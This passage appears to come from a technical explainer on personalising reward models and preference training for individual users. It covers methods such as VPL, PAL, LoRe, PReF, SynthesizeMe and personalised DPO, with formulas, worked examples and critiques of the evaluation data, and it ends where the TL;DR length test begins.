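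Training a separate reward model for each user, the simplest form of personalisation, came second on both simulated datasets. On TL;DR it was slightly worse than pooling, probably because each model could not learn from other workers' judgements about what makes a good summary. Sharing information between users through embeddings added 2 points on PersonalLLM and 6 on each of the other datasets.

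With 1,000 training pairs on P-SOUPS, the separate models scored 74% and the shared model 55%, presumably because the shared model needed more examples to tell apart users with opposite tastes. At the same size, the two methods tied on PersonalLLM and were within a point of each other on TL;DR. Most of the gains from sharing therefore appeared with far more feedback than the 16 to 30 pairs that PRISM offers for each participant.

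Some methods barely personalised. Adding a user identifier to the prompt scored within a point of pooling on P-SOUPS and two or three points below it on the other datasets. Showing a language model the user's most similar past choices gave results close to guessing, which Dong and colleagues attributed to the limits of a seven-billion-parameter model. Much stronger models are now available, so this is weak evidence against prompting with past choices. The study also found that personalisation could reduce a reward model's safety and reasoning scores.

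### The minority user and new users

Average accuracy can hide poor results for a user with unusual tastes. For the PersonalLLM user who agrees with the majority 33% of the time, the pooled model was right on 35% of pairs, so it had in effect learned to predict the majority. A separate reward model raised this to 71%. The shared model with embeddings had the best average but reached only 57% for this user, compared with 83% to 95% for the other seven. Its shared part probably still favoured the majority's tastes.

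Group preference optimisation had the highest accuracy for the minority user, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two others. Separate models were 2 and 5 points worse than the pooled model for two of the users it already served well. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would miss these differences, so it makes sense to report accuracy for each user.

Dong and colleagues also tested how well methods adapt to new PersonalLLM users with 30, 100 or 300 pairs each. The pooled model scored 74% for these users, and separate models trained on a full dataset scored 85%. Group preference optimisation reached 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100. Two simpler approaches hardly helped. The reward model of the most similar existing user scored 73–75%, and training the pooled model further on the new user's pairs lowered its score slightly, to 71–73%.

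Reaching 83% from 30 pairs is impressive, but simulated users never contradict themselves. If a real person had an 11% chance of slipping on each choice, then by the usual measure from information theory, thirty of their choices would be worth about fifteen perfectly reliable ones. Group preference optimisation also failed on P-SOUPS, scoring 51% even with the full training set, so its success with new users may depend on the kind of disagreement in PersonalLLM.

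### How consistent people are

Few researchers have asked people to judge the same pair of responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored details about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

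If slips are independent, a repeat rate of 68% puts the limit on accuracy at 80%. This estimate is rough, because chance alone could move the repeat rate by about ten points in either direction, which would put the limit anywhere from 69% to 88%. Participants could also answer "about the same", and the published rate appears to count a switch to that answer as a mismatch, even though it doesn't reverse the participant's choice.

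Participants were more consistent when they felt strongly, sticking with 74% of the answers they had called much better and 59% of those they had called slightly better. The researchers then trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" choices. Dropping PRISM pairs with small score gaps probably also leaves more reliable choices. But filtering makes the test easier for every model, pooled or personalised, so accuracies from filtered and unfiltered data aren't comparable.

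Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before trying to personalise to them. They accept that some inconsistency is harmless. A person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a model can reasonably learn it. Inconsistency is a bigger problem when people have no preference or when they react to wording. They compared the same person's ratings of prompts with the same meaning in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. In 17% of comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. If a person reacts to wording consistently, a personalised model may learn that reaction as though it were a preference.

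### Why the check is hard on PRISM

PRISM participants rarely rated the same text. In the 40 cases where more than one participant rated the same response to the same prompt, Kirk and colleagues found that the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. For example, eight people received the same reply to "hello" and gave it scores from 21 to 100. When one person rated identical texts, the average gap was only about 6 points, so imprecision with the slider cannot explain all of the spread between people.

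It still doesn't measure how much their preferences differ, because some people give high scores to everything and each person compared the response with a different set of alternatives. A pair can only be contested if at least two people rated the same two responses, and PRISM must have very few such cases. Without them, nobody can calculate the share of contested pairs or how often a participant agrees with the majority.

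Self-consistency is almost as hard to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which the same person had rated nearly identical prompts and responses. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). That percentage can't be used in the formula for the limit on accuracy, because a rating can change by 15 points without reversing the person's choice between two responses.

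Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 of the 136 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. In one, a person had rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. They judged that the scores in 25 of the 44 reflected no real preference. Because they had selected these cases for their large differences in score, the 44 don't show how common such behaviour is. They also treat the ratings as made at different times, which is doubtful for many of the cases, because PRISM normally shows two replies from the same model side by side. Very different scores for identical texts on one screen would suggest inattention, or a belief that the two scores ought to differ, and would be little evidence of whether tastes last.

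### Measuring differences without shared pairs

Another approach estimates which features of a response each person likes, using whatever pairs that person happened to judge. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two responses in each pair. It describes each dataset's differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model put the features into words, and a regression estimated how each one affected people's choices after allowing for length. Across seven datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of the predictive power of a full reward model, so they miss some of what people care about.

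The features also show which preferences a dataset can measure. In PRISM, responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Participants tended to like a neutral, formal tone, and they disliked both firm opinions and refusals to give any opinion on a controversial topic. Responses in Community Alignment differ more in content.

Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment to see which preferences vary between people, because many of its annotators had rated enough conversations to allow a separate estimate for each person. The most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Its effect varied almost twice as much between annotators as that of the next most divisive feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

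Movva and colleagues then personalised this single feature, learning each annotator's preference from up to 16 conversations. On the annotator's other conversations, this improved AUC, which measures how well a model ranks winners above losers, by at most 1.1%. Personalising more features would probably gain more, so this figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total possible gain. Still, it is a small gain from the most divisive feature in a large dataset of real people, and much smaller than the 37 points on P-SOUPS.

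A developer collecting new feedback can make the check much easier by giving all users a small common set of pairs and showing each user some of them again a few days later. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes such repeats, which it calls self-consistency monitoring, as a way to assess annotators' work. If users make the same choice again about 80% of the time, about 250 repeated judgements, such as five from each of 50 users, are enough to estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. The estimate is slightly less precise if some users are much more consistent than others.

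## Learning a reward model for each user

If users turn out to differ and to be reasonably consistent, a developer can replace the shared reward $r(x,y)$ with a reward $r_u(x,y)$ for each user $u$. The Bradley-Terry model keeps its form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2)\big)$$

This leaves open how one user's reward relates to another's. A method that shares little information between users can fit any taste but needs a lot of feedback from each person. Any method trained on PRISM must share a lot, and so must assume that people differ only in certain ways.

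### Separate models and user embeddings

A developer can train a separate reward model for each user, with no shared weights. The reward is $r_u(x,y) = r_{\theta_u}(x,y)$, where $\theta_u$ are the network weights trained on user $u$'s pairs alone. One attraction is privacy, since feedback can stay on the user's own device if the training happens there too, as Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaST*.

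The drawback is that such a model needs a lot of data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 comparisons from a single simulated user to bring the model to its full accuracy. With 5 to 40 answers, they got the best results by freezing the network and training only its final layer.

A shared model uses one set of network weights for everybody and takes the user as an extra input:

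$$r_u(x,y) = r_\theta(x, y, e_u)$$

Here $e_u$ is a user embedding, a set of learned numbers that represents user $u$'s preferences. All users' pairs train $\theta$, but only user $u$'s pairs train $e_u$. This design did best on average in Dong and colleagues' comparison. Adding a user identifier to the prompt had little effect in that comparison, presumably because a label such as "user 417" initially has no meaning to a language model.

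Embeddings exist only for seen users, those whose feedback was used in training. For an unseen user, the developer has to keep $\theta$ fixed and fit a new embedding to that person's answers. A handful of answers can't determine the whole embedding, which may hold hundreds of numbers that affect the reward in complicated ways.

### Inferring tastes from past choices

Variational preference learning (VPL) avoids this fitting by training a network to turn a user's past choices into an embedding. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats a user's tastes as a latent variable $z$, a set of unobserved numbers that influence every choice. The reward is $r_\theta(x,y,z)$. The network, an encoder $q_\psi$, takes the user's labelled pairs $D_u$ and outputs a probability distribution over $z$.

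Ideally, training would make the observed choices as likely as possible after averaging over every value that $z$ could take. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so VPL maximises a lower bound on its logarithm. For each pair, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\psi(z \mid D_u)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w,z) - r_\theta(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

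The expectation is high when values of $z$ sampled from the encoder predict the user's choices. The KL term keeps the encoder's output close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$, which discourages the encoder from giving each training user an arbitrary code of their own. Similar users should then get similar codes, and an unseen user's code should fall in a region covered in the reward model's training. Compared with standard preference training, the method additionally requires only that several pairs come from the same person.

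The spread of the distribution also measures how uncertain the system is about a user, and Poddar and colleagues use it to decide what to ask that user next.

For any per-user reward, comparisons only provide information about differences between rewards, and the learned scale can vary widely from user to user. This matters when a developer trains a language model on the rewards, because multiplying a user's rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so the model would move much further from the reference model for that user than for others. Poddar and colleagues address this by bringing the rewards onto a common, bounded scale with a scheme based on classifying pairs.

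VPL is fast with new users because its encoder stays fixed after training, but this also means that nothing corrects the encoder if it infers a user's preferences wrongly. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRe* that a user's code hardly changed as more answers came in. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests with simulated users, VPL did about as well as their own method with five answers per user but didn't improve between ten and twenty answers.

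### Prototype users

A cruder way to share data is to sort users into groups. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a method that learns $K$ reward models and assigns each user to the one that makes that user's choices most probable. Each model learns from all the data in its group, but neither model fits a user whose tastes fall between two groups.

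PAL allows for people in between. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from the ideal point model, which Coombs introduced in psychology. It assumes that each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and tends to prefer whichever response is closer to it. In PAL, the ideal point is a mixture of $K$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that all users share:

$$r_u(x,y) = -\,\big\|f(x,y) - f(a_u)\big\|^2, \qquad a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, p_k$$

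A user's weights $w_{u,k}$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The function $f$ is a small network that maps responses and ideal points into a space where distance matches people's judgements of similarity. For an unseen user, the developer keeps $f$ and the prototypes fixed and fits only the $K$ weights. Before the user has answered anything, the developer can start from the average weights of the seen users.

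Distances suit tastes that have a happy medium. Someone whose ideal answer has 100 words will prefer 90 words to 20 and also to 300. Expanding the square shows how users differ under this model:

$$r_u(x,y) = -\|f(x,y)\|^2 + 2\, f(a_u) \cdot f(x,y) - \|f(a_u)\|^2$$

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. The term $\|f(x,y)\|^2$ is the same for all users. Only the middle term is personal, and it is a weighted sum of the response's learned features. Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the model can represent someone who wants short answers about recipes and long ones about politics.

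### Weighted sums of shared reward functions

LoRe and PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, start directly from a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\, \phi_j(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

The functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_J$ are shared, and each gives a response a score of its own. Users differ only in their weights.

Recommendation systems use the same idea to predict film ratings. A table of rewards with a row for each of 1,000 users and a column for each of 10,000 responses has ten million entries. With six shared functions, the whole table can be computed from six weights per user and six scores per response, or 66,000 numbers. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank, which is where LoRe gets its name. Unlike films, responses are almost always new, so both methods train a network to compute the scores from the text.

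Suppose there are two functions, $\phi_1$ for how detailed a response is and $\phi_2$ for how friendly it is. Response $y_1$ is more detailed than $y_2$ but less friendly, and the difference in their scores is

$$d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2) = (1.0,\, -0.5)$$

Ana likes detail and friendliness equally and has weights $(0.5, 0.5)$. Ben dislikes detail and likes friendliness, with weights $(-1, 1)$. Their chances of preferring $y_1$ are

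$$\text{Ana: } \sigma(0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times (-0.5)) = \sigma(0.25) \approx 0.56$$

$$\text{Ben: } \sigma(-1 \times 1.0 + 1 \times (-0.5)) = \sigma(-1.5) \approx 0.18$$

A pooled model trained on equal numbers of people like Ana and Ben would predict about 0.37 for both.

Ben's weights are possible in PReF, but LoRe requires weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. To represent Ben, LoRe would need a function that favours brevity. If its shared functions included $-2\phi_1$ and $2\phi_2$, a weight of 0.5 on each would give Ben's reward exactly. LoRe can therefore express opposite tastes, but it may need more functions to do so, and it cannot represent anyone whose tastes are more extreme than its functions. PAL's prototypes have a similar limit.

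LoRe, the method by Bose and colleagues, freezes an existing reward model and uses the 4,096 numbers it computes for each response just before its final score. Each shared function is a learned weighted sum of those numbers. With ten functions and the 643 PRISM participants used for training, LoRe has about 47,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 2.4 million for the versions of VPL and PAL that Bose and colleagues tested. LoRe's training loss averages over each user's pairs before adding up users, so people who gave a lot of feedback don't dominate.

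Shenfeld and colleagues train both the network and the weights, but this training turned out to be unstable. Doubling every weight and halving every function leaves all the rewards unchanged, so the scale of either can't be determined from the data. They penalise large weights and start from an approximate solution found by factorising the table of observed choices. The learned functions have no names, but GPT-4 could label several, for example as "Informal vs. Formal", from the responses that scored highest and lowest on each.

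PReF's starting point requires many people to have judged the same pairs, which PRISM participants did not do. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o simulate PRISM participants from their survey answers, and collected 50 simulated judgements for each pair. PReF's results on PRISM are based on these simulated choices, whereas Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on participants' real choices.

Thonet and colleagues use shared functions that people can understand from the start. Their method, FaST, uses GPT-4o to propose 20 features, such as humour, on which the answers in a questionnaire differ. The questionnaire has fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible answers. A smaller language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature, so FaST only has to learn 20 weights for each user. Learning the weights for eight simulated users took 7 seconds on an ordinary processor,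 compared with 50 minutes on a high-end graphics chip to train a full reward model for each of them. However, FaST can't learn a preference about anything missing from the list of features.

### Fitting a new user's weights

With the functions fixed, adding a user to PReF is ordinary logistic regression. For each of the user's $n$ answers, let $d_s$ be the scores of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The weights are the solution to

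$$\min_{w}\; -\sum_{s=1}^{n} \log \sigma(w \cdot d_s) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

This problem has a single minimum, so the result doesn't depend on where the search starts. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, is essential when a user has given few answers. Without it, a user whose first answers all fit one pattern would get infinitely large weights, which amounts to assuming that the user never makes a mistake. LoRe minimises the same loss without the penalty, because its weights add up to 1 and so can't grow without limit.

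Suppose Ben is a new user and $\lambda = 1$. The system shows him the pair above, and he picks the friendlier, less detailed response, so $d_1 = (-1, 0.5)$. The estimated weights become $(-0.38, 0.19)$. One choice can only move the estimate along $d_1$, so it doesn't show whether Ben was avoiding detail or looking for friendliness.

In the next pair, one response is both more detailed and friendlier than the other, with a difference of $(0.5, 1.0)$. The current weights give a 50% chance that Ben will choose it. He does, and the estimated weights move to $(-0.19, 0.57)$. Their signs now match his true weights of $(-1, 1)$, but their sizes are too small because the penalty shrinks them towards zero. The estimate also makes friendliness three times as important to him as brevity, although the two matter equally.

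Pulling towards zero also means that a user who has answered nothing gets weights of zero, so the model rates a correct answer no higher than a wrong one. Replacing $\|w\|^2$ with $\|w - \bar w\|^2$, where $\bar w$ is the average of the seen users' weights, avoids this. New users then start with what most people like and move away from it only as their answers require.

### Choosing which questions to ask

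The second pair in Ben's example was a good question because it tested a combination of features that the first had left open. PReF finds such questions automatically. After each answer, it computes the matrix

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{s} \sigma(w \cdot d_s)\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d_s)\big)\, d_s d_s^{\top}$$

which records how much the answers so far have revealed about each direction in the space of weights. An answer counts for most when the model could not predict it. PReF then looks for the pair with the largest value of

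$$\sqrt{d^{\top} H^{-1} d}$$

This value is proportional to how far the predicted difference in reward could be from the true difference. After Ben's first answer, it is 0.98 for repeating the same pair and 1.12 for the pair that he saw next, so PReF would choose the new pair. PReF can also calculate which difference in scores would be most informative and steer a language model to write two responses with roughly that difference.

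With simulated users on PRISM prompts, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random. Real people would probably benefit less, because they make more mistakes and may find artificially contrasting responses odd. The method can also only target differences that the shared functions measure. If no function distinguishes religious from secular answers, PReF cannot choose questions to find out which a user prefers.

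When a questionnaire adapts to each person, users no longer answer the same questions, so it is not possible to check how much they disagree. FaST asks everyone the same questions, which allows that comparison, but some of the questions are redundant given a user's earlier answers. A sensible compromise would be to start everyone on the same few pairs and then have the system choose the rest based on each user's answers.

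### Describing the user in words

A reward model can also take a written description of the user. SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, produces one in three steps from the user's preference pairs, some of which it holds back for checking:

1. **Guess reasons.** A language model sees a prompt and two responses, guesses which one the user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the held-back choices.
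2. **Write a persona.** The model turns the surviving explanations into a short description of the user.
3. **Choose examples.** With the persona in the prompt, the method runs the guessing procedure ten more times and keeps the set of past choices that works best as examples.

The persona and examples go into the prompt of a language model, which then judges which of two new responses the user would prefer.

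The held-back choices help filter out explanations that sound plausible but predict nothing, but this test is weak when there are few of them. If a user has four held-back pairs and the explanations are useless, so that every prediction is a coin toss, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets all four right is $1 - (15/16)^{10}$, or about 48%.

SynthesizeMe searches for a good description separately for each user. PLUS, which Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes the summaries. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) describes a related method and spells out its reward. If $s$ is a summary of the user's history and the user later preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the summary earns

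$$R(s) = P_M(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, s)$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that a strong language model assigns to the user's actual choice after seeing the summary. A summary that only says the user likes good answers earns little, because it doesn't help to predict that person's choices. The method concentrates training on cases that a strong model predicts much better than a weak one. It also has the model write a summary from the early part of a history and then continue with a later part, as it would have to for a returning user.

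All these methods give each user one description. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) argues that this is a mistake because the same person may want different kinds of response to different prompts. Its method uses a list of 42 attributes, such as "Concise" and "Empathetic". For each of a user's past choices, it looks for the three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most raise the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar past prompt and adds that prompt's attributes to the new one. These two steps took about 5% of the total response time.

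Yu and colleagues show that the best attributes differ from prompt to prompt for the same person. This is only weak evidence that the person's tastes change, because there are 11,480 ways to choose three attributes from 42, and a single choice isn't enough to tell which three the user cared about. Their stronger evidence is that they predicted choices more accurately by looking up similar prompts than by using one set of attributes per user. However, this result may be partly an artefact, because they split each user's pairs at random and one PRISM prompt can produce several pairs, so a test prompt may also appear among the training prompts. Weighted sums can also handle some changes with context, since the functions $\phi_j(x,y)$ depend on the prompt as well as the response.

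### Numbers or words

The table compares methods that learn numbers for each user with those that write a description.

| | Learned numbers (VPL, PAL, LoRe, PReF) | Written description (SynthesizeMe, PLUS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data from other users | Many users' pairs, to train the shared part | Little for SynthesizeMe; many users' histories to train a summary writer |
| Data from a new user | Roughly 5 to 20 pairs | Roughly 5 to 15 pairs |
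| Adding a new user | One pass through an encoder, or a small regression | Up to a few hundred model calls, or one with a trained summary writer |
| Readability | Poor, unless the functions have names | Good |
| Scoring a response | Cheap | A call to a large model with a long prompt |
| Changing the underlying model | Usually means retraining | The text still works |

A readable persona may not describe the user accurately. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare personas with what PRISM participants had written about the AI system they wanted. With the largest model they tried, 56% of personas matched the right participant's statement, and about 47% matched a randomly chosen participant's. So most of the matches came from descriptions that would suit many people. The comparison probably underrates the personas a little, since PRISM participants' stated preferences poorly predicted what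 they chose. But a developer who shows users their personas should expect some users to accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone.

The examples in the prompt seem to contain information that the persona misses, because the most accurate versions of SynthesizeMe nearly always included them. Text transfers well between models. Personas and examples produced with a three-billion-parameter model also helped GPT-4o-mini, so a developer can prepare them cheaply and use them with a better model. A user can also correct a wrong sentence, which isn't possible with a list of 512 numbers.

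Learned numbers are the better choice for a service with many users and a lot of feedback, because the system can compute $\phi(x,y)$ once for each response and then get every user's reward with a small multiplication. A written description is easier for a new product, which has no pool of feedback to learn from. If the product has thousands of preference pairs, training a pooled reward model on them is a better first step, since Ryan and colleagues found that such a model predicted choices better than SynthesizeMe's prompts did. FaST is a reasonable compromise when users are willing to fill in a questionnaire.

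### Using the reward to produce answers

A reward model only scores responses, so the developer still needs a way to make the language model produce ones that score well.

The simplest way to use a per-user reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes $N$ responses, the user's reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model's weights, so it works even with models that the developer can only access through an API. Only the ranking of the responses matters, so the reward models of different users can score on different scales.

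A user's reward model can only select from the responses that the language model generates. If 10% of samples would suit a user, eight samples include at least one of them 57% of the time, and sixteen do so 81% of the time. When the samples are all alike, choosing among them makes little difference. To get more varied responses in a test with 28 volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4o to revise its own answer in many styles, such as formal and humorous. They then used each volunteer's reward model to choose among the revisions.

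Choosing the response with the highest estimated reward also favours responses that the reward model overrates. After Ben's two answers, his estimated weights were $(-0.19, 0.57)$. Suppose one candidate is very brief and neutral in tone, with scores of $(-1.5, 0)$, and another has average detail and a friendly tone, with scores of $(0, 1)$. Ben's true rewards are 1.5 and 1.0, so he would tend to prefer the brief one. The estimated rewards are 0.29 and 0.57, so the system shows him the friendly one. Drawing more samples makes such errors more likely to matter, because it gives the system more chances to find a response that is far too friendly.

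Steering the decoding applies the reward while the model is writing, by changing the probability of each next word. Weighted sums make this convenient. Suppose the developer has tuned one language model $\pi_j$ to each shared function, so that $\pi_j$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\phi_j/\beta}$. The best policy for user $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{w_u \cdot \phi/\beta}$. If the weights add up to 1, as in LoRe, this simplifies to

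$$\pi_u(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j(y \mid x)^{\,w_{u,j}}$$

A fixed set of $J$ models can therefore serve any number of users, each with their own weights on the models. Bose and colleagues show that the developer can skip the reward functions and learn the $J$ models and the users' weights jointly, using a version of the DPO loss. The formula holds for whole responses, but applying it one word at a time is an approximation. Running several models for every word is also slow, which is partly why Yu and colleagues put attributes in the prompt instead.

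The third option is to train the language model further on the user's reward. FaST repeatedly samples responses, ranks them with the reward model and trains on the ranking, either by imitating the best response or by applying DPO to pairs. With simulated users and a language model as judge, this improved personalisation about twice as much as best-of-N did with the same reward. It does the extra computation in a single round of training instead of for each answer, but the developer has to train and store something for every user, and repeat the training when the user's tastes change.

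One way round this is a single language model that takes the user's code as an input. Poddar and colleagues train such a model on VPL's rewards for many different values of $z$, so a new user only needs the encoder. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, published in September 2026, do without the reward model. They build on LoRA, a common technique that leaves a model's large weight matrices alone and learns a small correction $BA$ to each. Their version inserts the user's code between the two factors:

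$$\Delta W_u = B\, \mathrm{diag}(z_u)\, A$$

All users share $A$ and $B$, and each number in $z_u$ strengthens or weakens one of the shared adjustments. An encoder computes $z_u$ from a few of the user's past interactions in 0.02 to 0.07 seconds. Fine-tuning a LoRA correction on the same interactions takes nearly 0.4 seconds.

The reward models above learn from comparisons, but this method learns from examples of responses that suit the user. A product in which people edit the model's drafts collects such examples through normal use. With PRISM, a developer could use the highest-rated response to each prompt, but this would discard the information in the other responses, and the participant may not have much liked even the highest-rated of the four.

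## Personalised DPO: training one model with a learned representation of each user

P-DPO (personalised DPO) trains a single language model on all users' preference pairs, with a user embedding as an extra input. The model learns how to answer each user directly from the comparisons, so P-DPO needs no reward model. Li and colleagues proposed it in the paper that set out the problem of preference uniformity, and Kirk and colleagues used it in PRISM-X, where they call it personalised preference fine-tuning.

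### The user model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each one. P-DPO puts a few extra vectors, called soft tokens, in front of the prompt's vectors. Soft tokens don't correspond to any word, and training sets their values just as it sets the weights of a network. They affect the answer much as an instruction at the start of the prompt would, but they can represent a preference that nobody has put into words.

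A user embedding $e_u$ consists of $T_u$ soft tokens. In the Llama model that Kirk and colleagues trained, $d$ is 4,096, so ten soft tokens amount to 40,960 numbers. The part of the system that turns a user's identifier into an embedding is the user model, and its design determines how much users share. One version gives each user an individual offset:

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

Here $e_0$ is the generic embedding, which all users have in common, and $o_u$ belongs to user $u$ alone. The other version builds each embedding from $K$ shared vectors:

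$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, V_k$$

Each $V_k$ is a full set of $T_u$ soft tokens, and only the $K$ weights are specific to each user. Li and colleagues call this version cluster-based, because users would fall into clusters if each user's weight were all on one $V_k$. But the weights can take any values, so most users' representations will be mixtures. The PRISM-X settings combine the two ideas by adding $e_0$ to each user's mixture.

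Learning a separate offset of 40,960 numbers for each of PRISM's 1,396 participants would take about 57 million numbers. Building the offsets from ten shared vectors, with ten weights per person, would take about 424,000. A typical participant provides 16 to 30 pairs, which is too few to determine a separate offset but possibly enough to determine ten weights.

A developer can also add text about the user to the model's input, such as a profile or a statement of what the user wants from an AI system. The soft tokens then only have to capture what the text leaves out. A user who has given no feedback gets the generic embedding, along with their profile text if there is any.

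Li and colleagues describe a reward model built the same way. This is the shared model with user embeddings that did best in Dong and colleagues' comparison. In a reward model, the embedding can also replace the final layer. The reward is then $e_u \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is the vector the network computes just before its score. If each user's embedding is a weighted sum of $K$ shared vectors, the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ shared reward functions, as in LoRe and PReF. Soft tokens are more flexible because they pass through every layer of the network, but fitting a new user's weights is then no longer a simple regression.

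### The two-part loss

P-DPO changes the implicit reward from ordinary DPO so that it depends on the user:

$$\hat r_u(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, e_u) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never receives a user embedding. The normalising factor that cancelled in ordinary DPO now depends on the user as well as the prompt, but it still cancels, since one person judged both responses. The loss is

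$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l,u)}\Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(\hat r_u(x,y_w) - \hat r_u(x,y_l)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(\hat r_0(x,y_w) - \hat r_0(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r_0$ is the implicit reward with the generic embedding $e_0$ in place of $e_u$. Each pair therefore counts twice. The personal term asks the model to predict the choice knowing who made it, and the generic term asks for the same prediction without that knowledge. If there is profile text, it stays in the input for both terms and only the embedding changes.

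The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides the training between the two terms. At $\alpha = 0$, training does not update the individual offsets or weights, and the method reduces to pooled DPO with a few soft tokens shared by all users. At $\alpha = 1$, training never uses $e_0$ alone, so nothing ensures that the generic embedding will suit a new user.

As in ordinary DPO, $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. All users share one value of $\beta$, although a user with unusual tastes may need the model to move further from the reference than other users do. $K$ sets the number of directions in which embeddings can differ, and $T_u$ sets how much each embedding can express. The table gives the settings for the two experiments most relevant here.

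| Setting | TL;DR length test | PRISM-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | GPT-J (6 billion parameters), already tuned to summarise | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| User model | Offsets, or $K = 5$ | $K = 10$, plus the generic embedding |
| Soft tokens per user, $T_u$ | 10 | 10 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 |
| Rank of the LoRA correction | 8 | 8 |
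| Learning rate | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 32 |

Both experiments trained the language model with LoRA. Li and colleagues show that any loss that compares the probabilities of two responses can replace the DPO loss in both terms.

### One pair through a training step

Suppose a worker called Dana, who likes short summaries, reads a Reddit post and picks a short summary of it over a long one. The table gives made-up log-probabilities for the two summaries at some point in training, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$.

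| | Short (chosen) | Long (rejected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | −40 | −90 |
| Model with Dana's embedding | −39 | −92 |
| Model with the generic embedding | −41 | −89 |

With Dana's embedding, the short summary has gained 1 relative to the reference model and the long one has lost 2. The gap between their implicit rewards is $0.5 \times (1 + 2) = 1.5$, so the model gives an 82% chance to the choice that she made. With the generic embedding, the gap is $0.5 \times (-1 - 1) = -1$ and the chance is 27%, because most workers like longer summaries and the model has started to learn that. The loss for this pair is

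$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 1.31 \approx 0.76$$

The update then increases each gap with a strength equal to the term's share of the loss times the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. This strength is $0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.09$ for the personal term and $0.5 \times 0.73 = 0.37$ for the generic one. The personal term changes Dana's offset, the generic embedding and the LoRA correction, while the generic term changes only the last two. Other users' offsets stay the same, but everyone's answers shift slightly because all users share the generic embedding and the LoRA correction.

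Dana's choice has its strongest effect on the generic embedding, which is supposed to serve people unlike her. Other workers' pairs also train that embedding and counteract her effect on it, so by the vote-share formula the generic prediction settles near the fraction of people who prefer each summary. Only Dana's pairs train her offset, so it can move until the model predicts her own choices.

During training, each pair goes through the model twice, once with each embedding, so a step takes nearly twice as much compute as in pooled DPO.

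### The length test on TL;DR

Li and colleagues' main controlled test is the length experiment on Reddit summaries. They generated artificial choices for ten workers, seven who always preferred longer summaries and three who preferred shorter ones. Unlike pooled DPO, P-DPO could use the worker identifiers. The table shows the accuracy of the implicit reward on new pairs from these workers, for pooled DPO and several versions of P-DPO.

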